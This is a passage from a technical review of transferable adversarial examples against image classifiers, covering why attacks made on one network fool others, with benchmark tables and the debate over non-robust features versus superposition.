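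Covering the whole gap therefore requires an overshoot of about 20% for the ordinary network and 38% for the trained one. DeepFool's usual 2% is far too little, but the attack in this experiment had a budget of 5, about three times the distance to the first boundary. The overshoot figures are averages, so some images need more.

Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many separate directions lead to adversarial examples that transfer. The linear classifier gives a simple rule. If the boundary is at distance r, a perturbation whose direction has cosine α with the shortest route needs a length of r/α. It fits within the budget ε if α is at least r/ε. For directions at right angles to each other, the squared cosines add up to at most 1, so the number that can work is at most

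(ε/r)².

A budget of twice the shortest distance allows 4 such directions, and a budget of five times allows 25.

They used this rule to construct directions for real networks and then tested each one. For two fully connected digit networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the source model, and 25 of those also fooled the receiving model. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source model in 99% of cases and the receiving model in 89%. For two convolutional networks, 15 directions fooled the source model, and only 2 of those also fooled the receiving model. Mixtures still fooled the receiving model 63% of the time, perhaps because a mixture can point closer to the gradient than the individual directions do.

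Transfer is not inevitable, though. Tramèr and colleagues built an altered set of digits on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear classifier and a quadratic one.

Moving an image further along one classifier's gradient doesn't always make another classifier misclassify it. Liu and colleagues moved one photograph increasingly far along VGG-16's gradient and checked ResNet-152's prediction at each distance. The prediction switched back and forth between correct and wrong, and was wrong over four separate ranges of distance.

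Katzir and Elovici conclude that attackers who can't risk a failure won't rely on transfer, because they can't predict whether a given example will work, even if the two networks differ only in their random starting weights. But the attack in their digit experiment, described earlier, kept its examples very close to the source model's boundary, where small differences between networks matter most. Transfer may be much more predictable for attacks that push examples further past the boundary.

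### How attacks improved by 2026

The broadest comparison is the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which covers more than 100 attacks. Most use a ResNet-50 as the source model and an L∞ budget of 16/255 on 1,000 images. Untargeted attacks usually take ten steps and succeed if the classifier predicts any class other than the true one. The last column is for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and compares them with each other instead of sliding small filters across the image.

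| Untargeted attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| OPS, the best on average | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

The basic iterative method fools the source model far more often than FGSM does, but it fools every other network in the table less often. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2016 and suggested that the better a method fools its source model, the worse it may transfer. The last row shows this isn't a general rule. Wang and colleagues attribute the basic method's poor transfer to overfitting, meaning it fits its perturbation too closely to the source model.

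Momentum reduces this problem by remembering earlier gradients. At each step the attacker updates a running total g and moves the image by its sign:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁
xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹) )

Here μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and α is the step size. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, stops any single step from dominating the total.

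An invented example with one pixel value shows why this can help. Suppose that raising the value increases the loss on both networks with a slope of +1, but the source model's slope has an extra part that alternates between +3 and −3 from step to step. The attacker measures slopes of +4, −2, +4 and −2. The basic method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, which leaves it where it started. With μ = 1 and no rescaling, the alternating part largely cancels while the shared slope accumulates. The running totals are 4, 2, 6 and 4, so the pixel moves up every time.

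On a similar principle, the attacker can vary the input by randomly resizing the image and padding it back to a fixed size before computing each gradient. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops helping when the size changes, while a sturdier pattern keeps helping. Expectation over transformation, described in the previous section, uses the same idea to make adversarial images that still work when photographed. A second network has different filters, so patterns that don't depend on exact alignment should be more likely to fool it too.

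OPS combines many random transformations with random perturbations while searching for an adversarial image. Its images got past the diffusion purifier DiffPure on 88.9% of attempts, compared with 8.7% for the basic iterative method, even though OPS had no access to the purifier. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the budget in DiffPure's original ImageNet tests.

Making another classifier predict a chosen class is still much harder than making it predict any wrong class. The table compares four methods that Wang and colleagues ran with and without a target class, using 300 steps for the targeted versions. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to use at each step, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, and BFA disrupts features inside the source model.

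| Method | VGG-16, any wrong class | VGG-16, chosen class | Transformer, any wrong class | Transformer, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 4.2% | 52.7% | 1.0% |

All four methods fool VGG-16 on more than 94% of images, but their success rate at making it predict a chosen class ranges from 4.2% to 80.5%. A high untargeted rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker can choose the predicted class. L2T's targeted results are the best in the benchmark and far above the 2016 results of 0% to 4%, with a smaller perturbation.

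Wang and colleagues also attacked several networks together, but they did not reproduce Liu and colleagues' success with targeted attacks. When they used a simple average over four convolutional networks, the targeted attack produced the chosen class on fewer than 1% of images for each of four transformers. The transformers differ more from the attacked networks than Liu and colleagues' receiving models did. Wang and colleagues also allowed much smaller changes to the images. No pixel value could change by more than 16, so the root-mean-square change couldn't exceed 16, whereas it averaged about 30 for Liu and colleagues' targeted images.

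### What predicts the same mistake

Waseda and colleagues studied what determines whether a receiving model is not fooled, makes a different mistake or makes the same mistake. They trained networks on three ten-class image collections and varied how similar the receiving model was to the source model. Some receiving models had a different architecture, some had the same architecture but different starting weights, and some were earlier versions of the source model. From each collection, they used 2,000 test images that all the networks classified correctly.

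Most of the receiving models' errors were the same mistakes the source model made. Across receiving models, the rate of same mistakes correlated with the overall error rate at above 0.99. Same mistakes were also more common when the two models' boundaries were closer together, with a correlation below −0.90 between the rate of same mistakes and the distance between the boundaries. Waseda and colleagues measured this distance in the same way as Tramèr and colleagues.

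The first correlation is less informative than it looks because same mistakes make up most of the errors, so the two shares would tend to rise and fall together whatever the cause. The correlation with distance is better evidence because the distance measurement doesn't use the wrong labels. But that measurement does use the source model's adversarial direction, so it comes close to measuring untargeted transfer.

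Different mistakes were harder to predict. They occurred even between networks with the same architecture and starting weights, making up around 20% of outcomes there for one-step targeted attacks on STL-10, a collection of 96-pixel photographs. They also occurred between the source model and its earlier versions. Larger perturbations made same mistakes more common, but the share of different mistakes stayed almost constant or rose.

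Waseda and colleagues expected different mistakes to become rarer if the attacker used several networks. They made targeted examples from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using either a ResNet-18 alone or a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, and tested them on a VGG-16.

| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| VGG-16 not fooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
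| Different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| Same mistake | 426 | 842 |

The number of different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, as expected, but the joint attack also failed on the ResNet-18 much more often. Among the images that did fool it, different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2% and same mistakes from 9.3% to 28.0%. The second network clearly makes both classifiers more likely to make the same mistake. It makes different mistakes rarer in total, but not as a share of the images that fooled the ResNet-18.

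### How much agreement the runner-up explains

As noted earlier, two networks can agree on a wrong label simply because both already found that class the most plausible alternative.

Liu and colleagues studied untargeted examples made on VGG-16. When two networks both misclassified an image, they assigned it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. Liu and colleagues called these percentages "surprisingly high", since random selection among the 999 wrong classes would produce agreement in 0.1% of cases. But by the estimate in an earlier section, two networks with identical rankings could agree about 21% of the time even if their wrong answers were independent. VGG-16 agreed with the other four networks in 17% to 23% of cases. The 21% estimate came from another network and attack, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the agreement could be mostly due to shared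 runners-up.

The results of Ozbulak and colleagues support the same conclusion. In most of their transferred errors, the wrong class already ranked high for the clean image. They also used ImageNet's class hierarchy to check how often the wrong class came from the same group of animals as the right one. The last column shows the rate expected if the wrong class were random.

| Animal in the picture | Classes in the group | Wrong label from the same group | Expected by chance |
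|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

When a picture of a dog fooled another network, the network usually chose another breed of dog. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether such an error should count as a successful attack. It may be harmless in practice, and it is weak evidence that the two networks share an unusual flaw.

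A same-label rate therefore needs a runner-up baseline. For each image, the researcher records the receiving model's second-ranked class before the attack and checks whether it matches the adversarial label. Suppose two networks are both wrong on 600 images and give the same wrong label to 240 of them, or 40%. If that label was already the receiving model's runner-up for 200 of the 240, a near-tie before the attack could explain those matches. Only the other 40 images, or 7% of the 600, would need a different explanation.

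Choosing a target class very different from the true one largely avoids the problem. A network is unlikely to rank "sea lion" second for a photo of a pug, and noise never produced the targets Liu and colleagues used. Their matching rates of 11% to 46% are therefore much better evidence than similar rates from untargeted attacks that a perturbation pushes different networks towards the same class.

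Waseda and colleagues' experiment with photographs of 100 aircraft variants fits this account. Untargeted attacks often caused the same mistake on both networks. The variants look alike, and the closest wrong one may well be the same for both networks, though the researchers found the agreement intriguing with so many classes. Targeted attacks caused the same mistake less often, but still in more than the 1% of errors expected by chance.

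### Steering the search towards natural images

In the projection experiments described earlier, researchers usually finished a perturbation and then removed part of it. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (September 2026) instead uses projection during the search to improve transfer. It argues that ordinary attacks drift away from the manifold of natural images, into regions where different networks' boundaries have little in common. Near the manifold, training has shaped all the networks in similar ways, so a perturbation that crosses one network's boundary there is more likely to cross another's.

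If P is the projection, the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises

L( F(P(x + δ)), y ).

The source model's input is the projected image, so changes that P removes don't raise the loss and nothing steers the search toward them. The attacker then sends the unprojected image, x + δ, to the receiving model.

Before the main attack, the method also runs a few rounds of search for an initial perturbation that raises the loss on several slightly altered copies of the source model. The test used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255) and 12 receiving models. The method raised the average success rate over 16 combinations of existing attacks made on a ResNet-50 from 22.52% to 39.28%. The table shows the two parts of the method separately for plain PGD.

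| Version of PGD | Average success on 12 networks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.24% |
| Projection only | 20.21% |
| Learned starting point only | 20.04% |
| Both | 28.59% |

Each part adds about five points alone, and together they add more than 13. But these results only weakly support the manifold explanation. The starting point comes from attacking several versions of a network, which helps transfer for reasons unrelated to projection. The default "projection" is just resizing, which the paper describes as an approximation that takes little compute. Resizing removes fine detail from any image, natural or not, and random resizing already helped in the benchmark.

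Using an image generator as the projection added another four to five points but took more computation. The manifold account predicts this gain, since a generator should approximate the set of natural images more closely. The gain may also arise just because a generator is better at filtering out patterns that only one network responds to.

The gains also varied with the receiving model. For plain PGD, average success rose from 22.22% to 43.42% on ordinary convolutional networks, but only from 8.01% to 12.06% on transformers.

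### Why transfer rates are hard to compare

Published transfer rates often differ for reasons other than the quality of the attack, such as the size of the perturbation allowed. The momentum attack from a ResNet-50 fooled Inception v3 on 37.4% of images in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and on 26.58% in the manifold paper, which allowed perturbations about half as large. The two papers also used different images, and only the manifold paper reports leaving out misclassified images.

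Images that a network misclassifies before any attack can account for most of an attack's score. On the adversarially trained network in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the lowest score of any untargeted attack was 38.4%, while most targeted attacks produced their chosen class on less than 1% of images. If the 38.4% consists entirely of initial errors, OPS's score of 60.9% means that it flipped about 37% of the correct predictions. The 7.5% for the basic iterative method on the vision transformer may also be mostly initial errors.

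Transfer also depends on the source model. Su and colleagues tested 306 pairs of ImageNet networks and found that examples made on VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred significantly better than those made on other networks, whichever attack was used. Examples from VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but examples from Inception-v2 fooled VGG-16 much less often. A new attack tested only with a VGG source model could therefore look better than an older one tested with an Inception source model.

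Two papers that report results for "ResNet-50" may have tested different networks. Wang and colleagues point out that a widely used software library now supplies updated ResNet weights, which were trained with more varied images and are harder to fool. Networks also take in images of different sizes, and Su and colleagues found that resizing adversarial examples to fit can sharply reduce transfer, so resizing may account for some of the apparent difference between two networks.

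New attacks can also look good because their designers compare them with weak ones. In the benchmark, VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from points near the image, succeeded 52.7% of the time on average. Two later attacks of the same general type, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Many recent attacks also compute gradients for many copies of each image, so some of their advantage may come from extra computation. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation an attack uses. They also recommend saving adversarial images in an ordinary file format before testing them, so that the results include the effect of rounding.

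## Why would different classifiers share a wrong prediction?

Shared runner-ups explain some of the agreement between classifiers, but much less of it when the attacker chooses which wrong class to target. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran a targeted L2 PGD attack with a budget of 2.5 on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. A second, separately trained ResNet-18 assigned the target class to 82.5% of the attacked images. Only one of the nine possible targets can be an image's runner-up, so shared runner-ups can hardly explain most of these matches.

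The perturbations must contain something that both networks treat as evidence for the target class. Researchers disagree about whether this shared evidence comes from patterns in the photographs or from the way networks store what they learn.

### Patterns that predict the class but are easy to change

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain faint patterns that help to identify a class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal is. Suppose there are two classes, with y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if

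the average of y × f(x) is above zero,

and robust if

the average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is also above zero.

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. Suppose ear shape scores +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and no perturbation within the budget can change the score by more than 0.1. Its worst-case average is 0.9, so ear shape is robust. A faint texture might have an average of 0.6, but if a perturbation can change its score by 2, its worst-case average is −1.4, so it is non-robust. An attacker can make the texture indicate the wrong class without changing the ears.

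Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, including texture. Two networks trained on similar photographs would probably learn many of the same textures. A perturbation that adds a "cat" texture to a photograph of a dog should then push both networks towards "cat". The theory therefore predicts that the networks will give the same wrong label, not just that both will be wrong.

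### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea as follows:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. For each training image, pick a target class and use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network predict it.
3. Save the altered image with the target class as its label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

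On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5, which is about 2.3 steps of 1/255 per value if the change is spread evenly. The new training set looks completely mislabelled to a person. In one version the target was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every ship "truck". The researchers also used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

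| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set for the last row, images that look like dogs are always labeled "frog". A network that relied on visible shapes would therefore call clean dogs frogs and misclassify almost every clean test image. The new CIFAR-10 network instead gave the true class to 43.7% of clean test images and the next class to only 16.2%, so the perturbations influenced what it learned more than the visible objects did.

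When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the result reversed. The new network classified 5.8% of images as their true class and 65.5% as the next class. Small perturbations change an adversarially trained network's predictions much less often, so they add few useful patterns for the new network to learn.

### Two other readings of the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that the perturbations may also contain weak traces of robust features. For example, a perturbation could make a dog's ears slightly more like a cat's. With random targets, ear shape starts out unrelated to the labels, so even a slight change creates a correlation that the new network can learn. Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version.

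Leakage can't easily explain the version with fixed targets. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that ear shape still strongly indicates the original class in that version, and a small perturbation can't reverse this association. A network that learned from ear shape would therefore do worse on clean images.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify clean images from a training set of unaltered images that are all mislabelled. Wallace sees the original experiment as one case of a network learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result but think it supports their theory. A fairly accurate model might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network trained on that mistake learns the same association, which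 helps it recognise real frogs.

That reply seems right, because errors can teach a new network about real photographs only if they carry information about them. But Wallace's result also means that high accuracy after training on wrong labels is not unique to adversarial perturbations.

### From the experiment to transfer

If the theory is correct, architectures that learn well from a ResNet-50's perturbations should also be easy to fool with its adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images and measured their accuracy on clean photographs. They then attacked ordinary networks of the same architectures with examples made on a ResNet-50. The architectures that had learned more from the fixed-target images were also fooled more often. The same was true when they counted a network as fooled only if it predicted the attacker's target class.

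The trend comes from only five architectures, and networks built like a ResNet-50 may respond to images as a ResNet-50 does mainly because of their similar design, rather than because of the photographs. The experiment shows that learning and transfer are correlated, but not that shared patterns in the data cause both.

Tramèr and colleagues found that different networks share many adversarial directions, which Ilyas and colleagues suggest correspond to non-robust features. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the decision boundaries of different models are close together in arbitrary directions, including ones unrelated to an attack. This closeness suggests a broader similarity, in which networks trained for the same task compute similar functions around each image.

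### Adversarial examples made not to transfer

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can avoid whatever different networks share. The method uses the network under attack, f, and ten other ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, with different random starting weights. For a target class k, it searches within the budget for the perturbation that minimises

L(f, x + δ, k) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y).

The first term pushes f towards the target, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class y. Nakkiran then tested the images on a new ResNet-18. The last two columns below come from repeating the relabelling experiment with the next class as the target. The L∞ budget was 8/255.

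| Attack | Network under attack gives the target | New network gives the target | After relabelling: true class on clean images | After relabelling: next class on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

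Nakkiran's method fooled the original network almost every time, but the new network hardly ever assigned its images to the target class. A network trained on those images learned almost nothing about real photographs. In the second and fourth rows, the network learned to recognize the visible objects under the wrong labels.

Nakkiran calls these examples "bugs", meaning quirks of one classifier rather than properties of the data. A classifier can have both shared and private adversarial examples, and the choice of attack determines which kind is found. A low same-label survival rate may therefore reflect the attack more than the classifiers.

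Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also think Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between features and transfer, because the perturbations stopped being useful for learning when they stopped transferring. This is fair, but Nakkiran's attack would remove anything the other networks respond to, whatever its origin. The evidence that the shared part helps classify real images comes instead from the PGD rows, where a new network could learn from it.

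Nakkiran also built a dataset whose images have no easily reversible pattern. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image under a perturbation of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but memorising the wrong labels then moved its decision boundary close to nearly every image.

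### Do the patterns help with other tasks?

If non-robust features are genuinely informative, we might expect them to help networks that learn without labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested three such training methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same picture, masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal features and measured its accuracy.

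They used two versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had designed. To make a "robust" image, a program starts from an unrelated photograph and changes it until its internal features in an adversarially trained network match those of a chosen training image. The same procedure with an ordinary network produces a "non-robust" image. Ilyas and colleagues got 85.40% clean accuracy from ordinary supervised training on the robust version and 87.68% from the same training on the non-robust version.

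Li and colleagues divided the accuracy from each version by the accuracy from ordinary photographs. The lowest ratio across the four training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training rather than "real" features.

Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception v3 that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks with different training objectives, even when both were ResNet-50s. Whether classifiers share a wrong label may therefore depend on whether they share a training objective as well as data.

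This rules out a strong version of the theory, in which the data alone determine which patterns every network uses. It doesn't contradict the version that Engstrom and colleagues defend, in which the data may contain a useful pattern that not every model learns. The disagreement is partly about what "useful" means. A texture that predicts "cat" in new photographs is useful to a classifier even if it doesn't help another network fill in a missing patch.

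Li and colleagues also questioned the robust version of the dataset. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, a network trained on it in the ordinary way had a robust accuracy of 21.85% at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for one trained on ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues built a similar dataset and trained a network on it by contrastive learning. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.23% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, which allows larger changes than the L2 budget. They argue that vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone.

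### Why a slightly robust source transfers better

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on relabelled images with fixed targets, as Ilyas and colleagues had, and tested them on images built to contain only robust features.

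Training had paired robust features with the wrong classes, so these networks should have scored below chance if the two kinds of feature were unrelated. They instead scored 21.8% to 25.4% on the nine-class ImageNet images, compared with 11.1% for guessing. On most of the CIFAR-10 test sets, they scored 11.1% to 14.3%, barely above the 10% expected by chance.

If this is right, a source model with some adversarial training should produce more transferable attacks, because it relies on the sturdier parts of patterns that other networks also use. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, using 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes and a budget of 16/255. The source was always a ResNet-50, and the columns give the L2 budget of its adversarial training. The CLIP network learns to match pictures with written descriptions instead of class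 labels.

| Receiving model gives the target class | Ordinary source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Training at a budget of 0.1, far less than one colour step per pixel value, raised the success rate on the vision transformer from 3.9% to 33.4%. The CLIP results also qualify Li and colleagues' finding, since they show that attacks can transfer between models with different training objectives if the source model is suitable.

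Networks that share a wrong label may also represent the image in similar ways. Springer and colleagues altered images until the source's last internal layer responded as it would to a very different photograph. They then measured the cosine similarity between the receiving model's responses to the altered image and to that photograph. With an ordinary source, the average was 0.333 for VGG-16 and 0.085 for EfficientNet-B4. It rose to 0.528 and 0.237 with the source trained at 0.1, but was only 0.333 and 0.074 with a source trained at 5.

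Cosines may have different baselines for different receiving models, so the comparison is fairest within one model. An ordinary source made EfficientNet-B4 predict the chosen class for 39.6% of images, although it transferred internal responses about as poorly as the very robust source did. Springer and colleagues infer that ordinary networks may share only a few very vulnerable features. Two networks can have a high same-label survival rate without having similar representations overall.

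Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, offer another explanation for the rise and fall. They focus on two quantities:

- Smoothness is how little the source model's gradient changes as the image moves.
- Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients at the same image.

Adversarial training makes the source smoother, so an attack is less likely to follow sudden changes in slope specific to it, but it also makes the source's gradients less like those of ordinary networks. The gain in smoothness matters more when the perturbations used in training are small, and the loss of similarity matters more when they are large. Zhang and colleagues suspect that similarity falls because adversarial training uses images that lie off the manifold of natural photographs.

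The two explanations can both be true, since networks that use the same features should tend to have similar gradients. But smoothness is a property of the source network alone, so a smoother source could raise the same-label survival rate even if the two networks had no more in common.

### When features share directions

The second main account concerns how networks represent features internally. A layer's output is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space, as an image can. Many researchers think networks represent a feature, such as "whiskers", as a direction in this space. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Evidence for one feature then also changes how strongly the network detects others, an unwanted effect called interference.

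Suppose a layer has only two numbers but must keep track of three classes. It uses these directions, each of length 1:

- dog: (1, 0)
- cat: (0, 1)
- frog: (−0.6, 0.8)

The cat and frog directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.8. The layer multiplies each class's direction by the evidence for that class and adds the results. A class's score is the dot product of that sum with the class's direction.

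An image with 1 unit of dog evidence, 0.3 of cat and none of frog produces the point (1, 0.3), and the network predicts "dog". If an attacker adds 0.6 units of frog evidence, the point moves to (0.64, 0.78). The scores become 0.64 for dog, 0.78 for cat and 0.24 for frog, so the network predicts "cat". The image still contains more dog evidence than anything else, and the attacker added no cat evidence.

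The attacker can use a smaller perturbation by changing all three kinds of evidence. Moving from "dog" to "cat" means moving along (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The dot products of this vector with the dog, cat and frog directions are −1, 1 and 1.4. The shortest perturbation changes the evidence in those proportions, by about −0.18, +0.18 and +0.25. The frog evidence changes most, although "frog" is neither the original class nor the target.

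With three dimensions and three directions at right angles, frog evidence would not affect the cat and dog scores. The attacker would have to lower the dog evidence by 0.35 and raise the cat evidence by 0.35, which would make them equal. Any further change would put more cat than dog evidence in the image, so "cat" would be the correct answer.

### From shared geometry to shared mistakes

Stevinson and colleagues prove the general rule for linear networks. To raise the score of class k relative to class j as much as possible within an L2 budget, the perturbation should be proportional to

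Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes.

They tested this on artificial data similar to the example, where the true class is always the one with the most evidence. PGD perturbations closely matched the formula, with an average cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried.

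On this account, whether a perturbation transfers depends on how the second network arranges its directions relative to one another. If the second network rotates all the directions in the example together, their dot products don't change and the same perturbation works. If it instead places frog at (0.6, −0.8), the perturbation of −0.18, +0.18 and +0.25 reduces the dog's lead over the cat only from 0.70 to 0.69, because the added frog evidence cancels almost all of the rest of the attack.

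Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together in the training data. Networks tend to arrange features so that those that often appear together interfere less with each other. More structure in the data leaves fewer good arrangements, so networks with different starting weights become more alike.

| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement in different networks | Average transfer rate |
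|---|---|---|
| Independent for every class | Varies widely | 5% |
| Classes appear in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Each class tends to appear with its neighbours in a ring | Nearly identical | 98% |

These networks all classified more than 95% of clean inputs correctly, so accurate networks that have learned the same task can share almost no adversarial examples. The 98% figure is less surprising given that two linear networks whose input and output directions differ only by a rotation give identical scores to every input, so every attack on one must transfer to the other. The more informative result is that structure in the data made separate networks converge on the same solution.

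### Does it hold for photographs?

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and STL-10, which has ten. Each model had a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they measured the correlation across classes between two quantities. The first is the overlap between a class's direction and the direction from the original class to the target. The second is an estimate of how much the perturbation changes that class's score. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have raised the correlation automatically.

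| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The correlation falls as the layer gets wider, as predicted, but part of this trend may come from the measurement. The scores are weighted sums of the layer's values, so the two lists will be similar whenever an attack moves the layer's point roughly from the original class towards the target. There are few other ways to move in two dimensions, as in the top CIFAR-10 figure, but many in ten.

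The narrowest CIFAR-10 network was also less accurate on clean images than the widest (58.7% versus 89.3%). Lower accuracy doesn't seem to explain the overlap itself, because ResNet-50s with narrow layers kept higher accuracy and still had more overlap between class directions.

A network without a narrow layer can behave as if it had one. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers of this kind and increased the weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

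Networks with different starting weights also arranged their classes similarly. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between their patterns of overlap was 0.99 for the narrowest layer and 0.80 for the widest. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, were closer together. This shared arrangement could also explain why networks share runners-up, because a network shown a photograph of a dog gives a high score to any class whose direction overlaps with "dog".

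### Changing robustness and measuring superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether the number of features a network packs into each dimension affects its vulnerability to attack, and vice versa. Their small networks compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then tried to reconstruct them. When each feature appeared less often in the data, the networks packed more features into each dimension and mostly became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

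Nobody can count all the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly for ImageNet. They used a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's values from a small number of learned features, and expected its errors to be larger when there is more superposition. Errors were smaller for ResNet-18s with more adversarial training. In the last stage of the network, PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as clean images did.

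Both results fit the theory, but a layer whose values vary in fewer directions might also be easier to rebuild, whether or not its features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis could test how changing robustness in ResNet-18 affected this measure, but they had no way to change superposition directly and test its effect on robustness. Their clearest evidence that superposition causes vulnerability therefore comes from the small networks.

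They suggest that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make a narrower claim, that superposition is enough to cause them but may not be necessary. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares supports the narrower claim, because the vulnerability required wrong training labels. The vision transformer results also support it, because attacks still succeeded when the final layer had one dimension per class and the directions overlapped only slightly. However, features may still have overlapped in earlier layers.

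### What would tell the accounts apart

Under both accounts, networks trained on similar data should often give an adversarial example the same wrong label, even when the attacker picks an unlikely one. A high same-label survival rate, after allowing for cases where the networks already shared a second most likely label, is evidence that they respond similarly to a perturbation. But we can't tell from it whether they learned the same faint texture or arranged their features in the same overlapping pattern.

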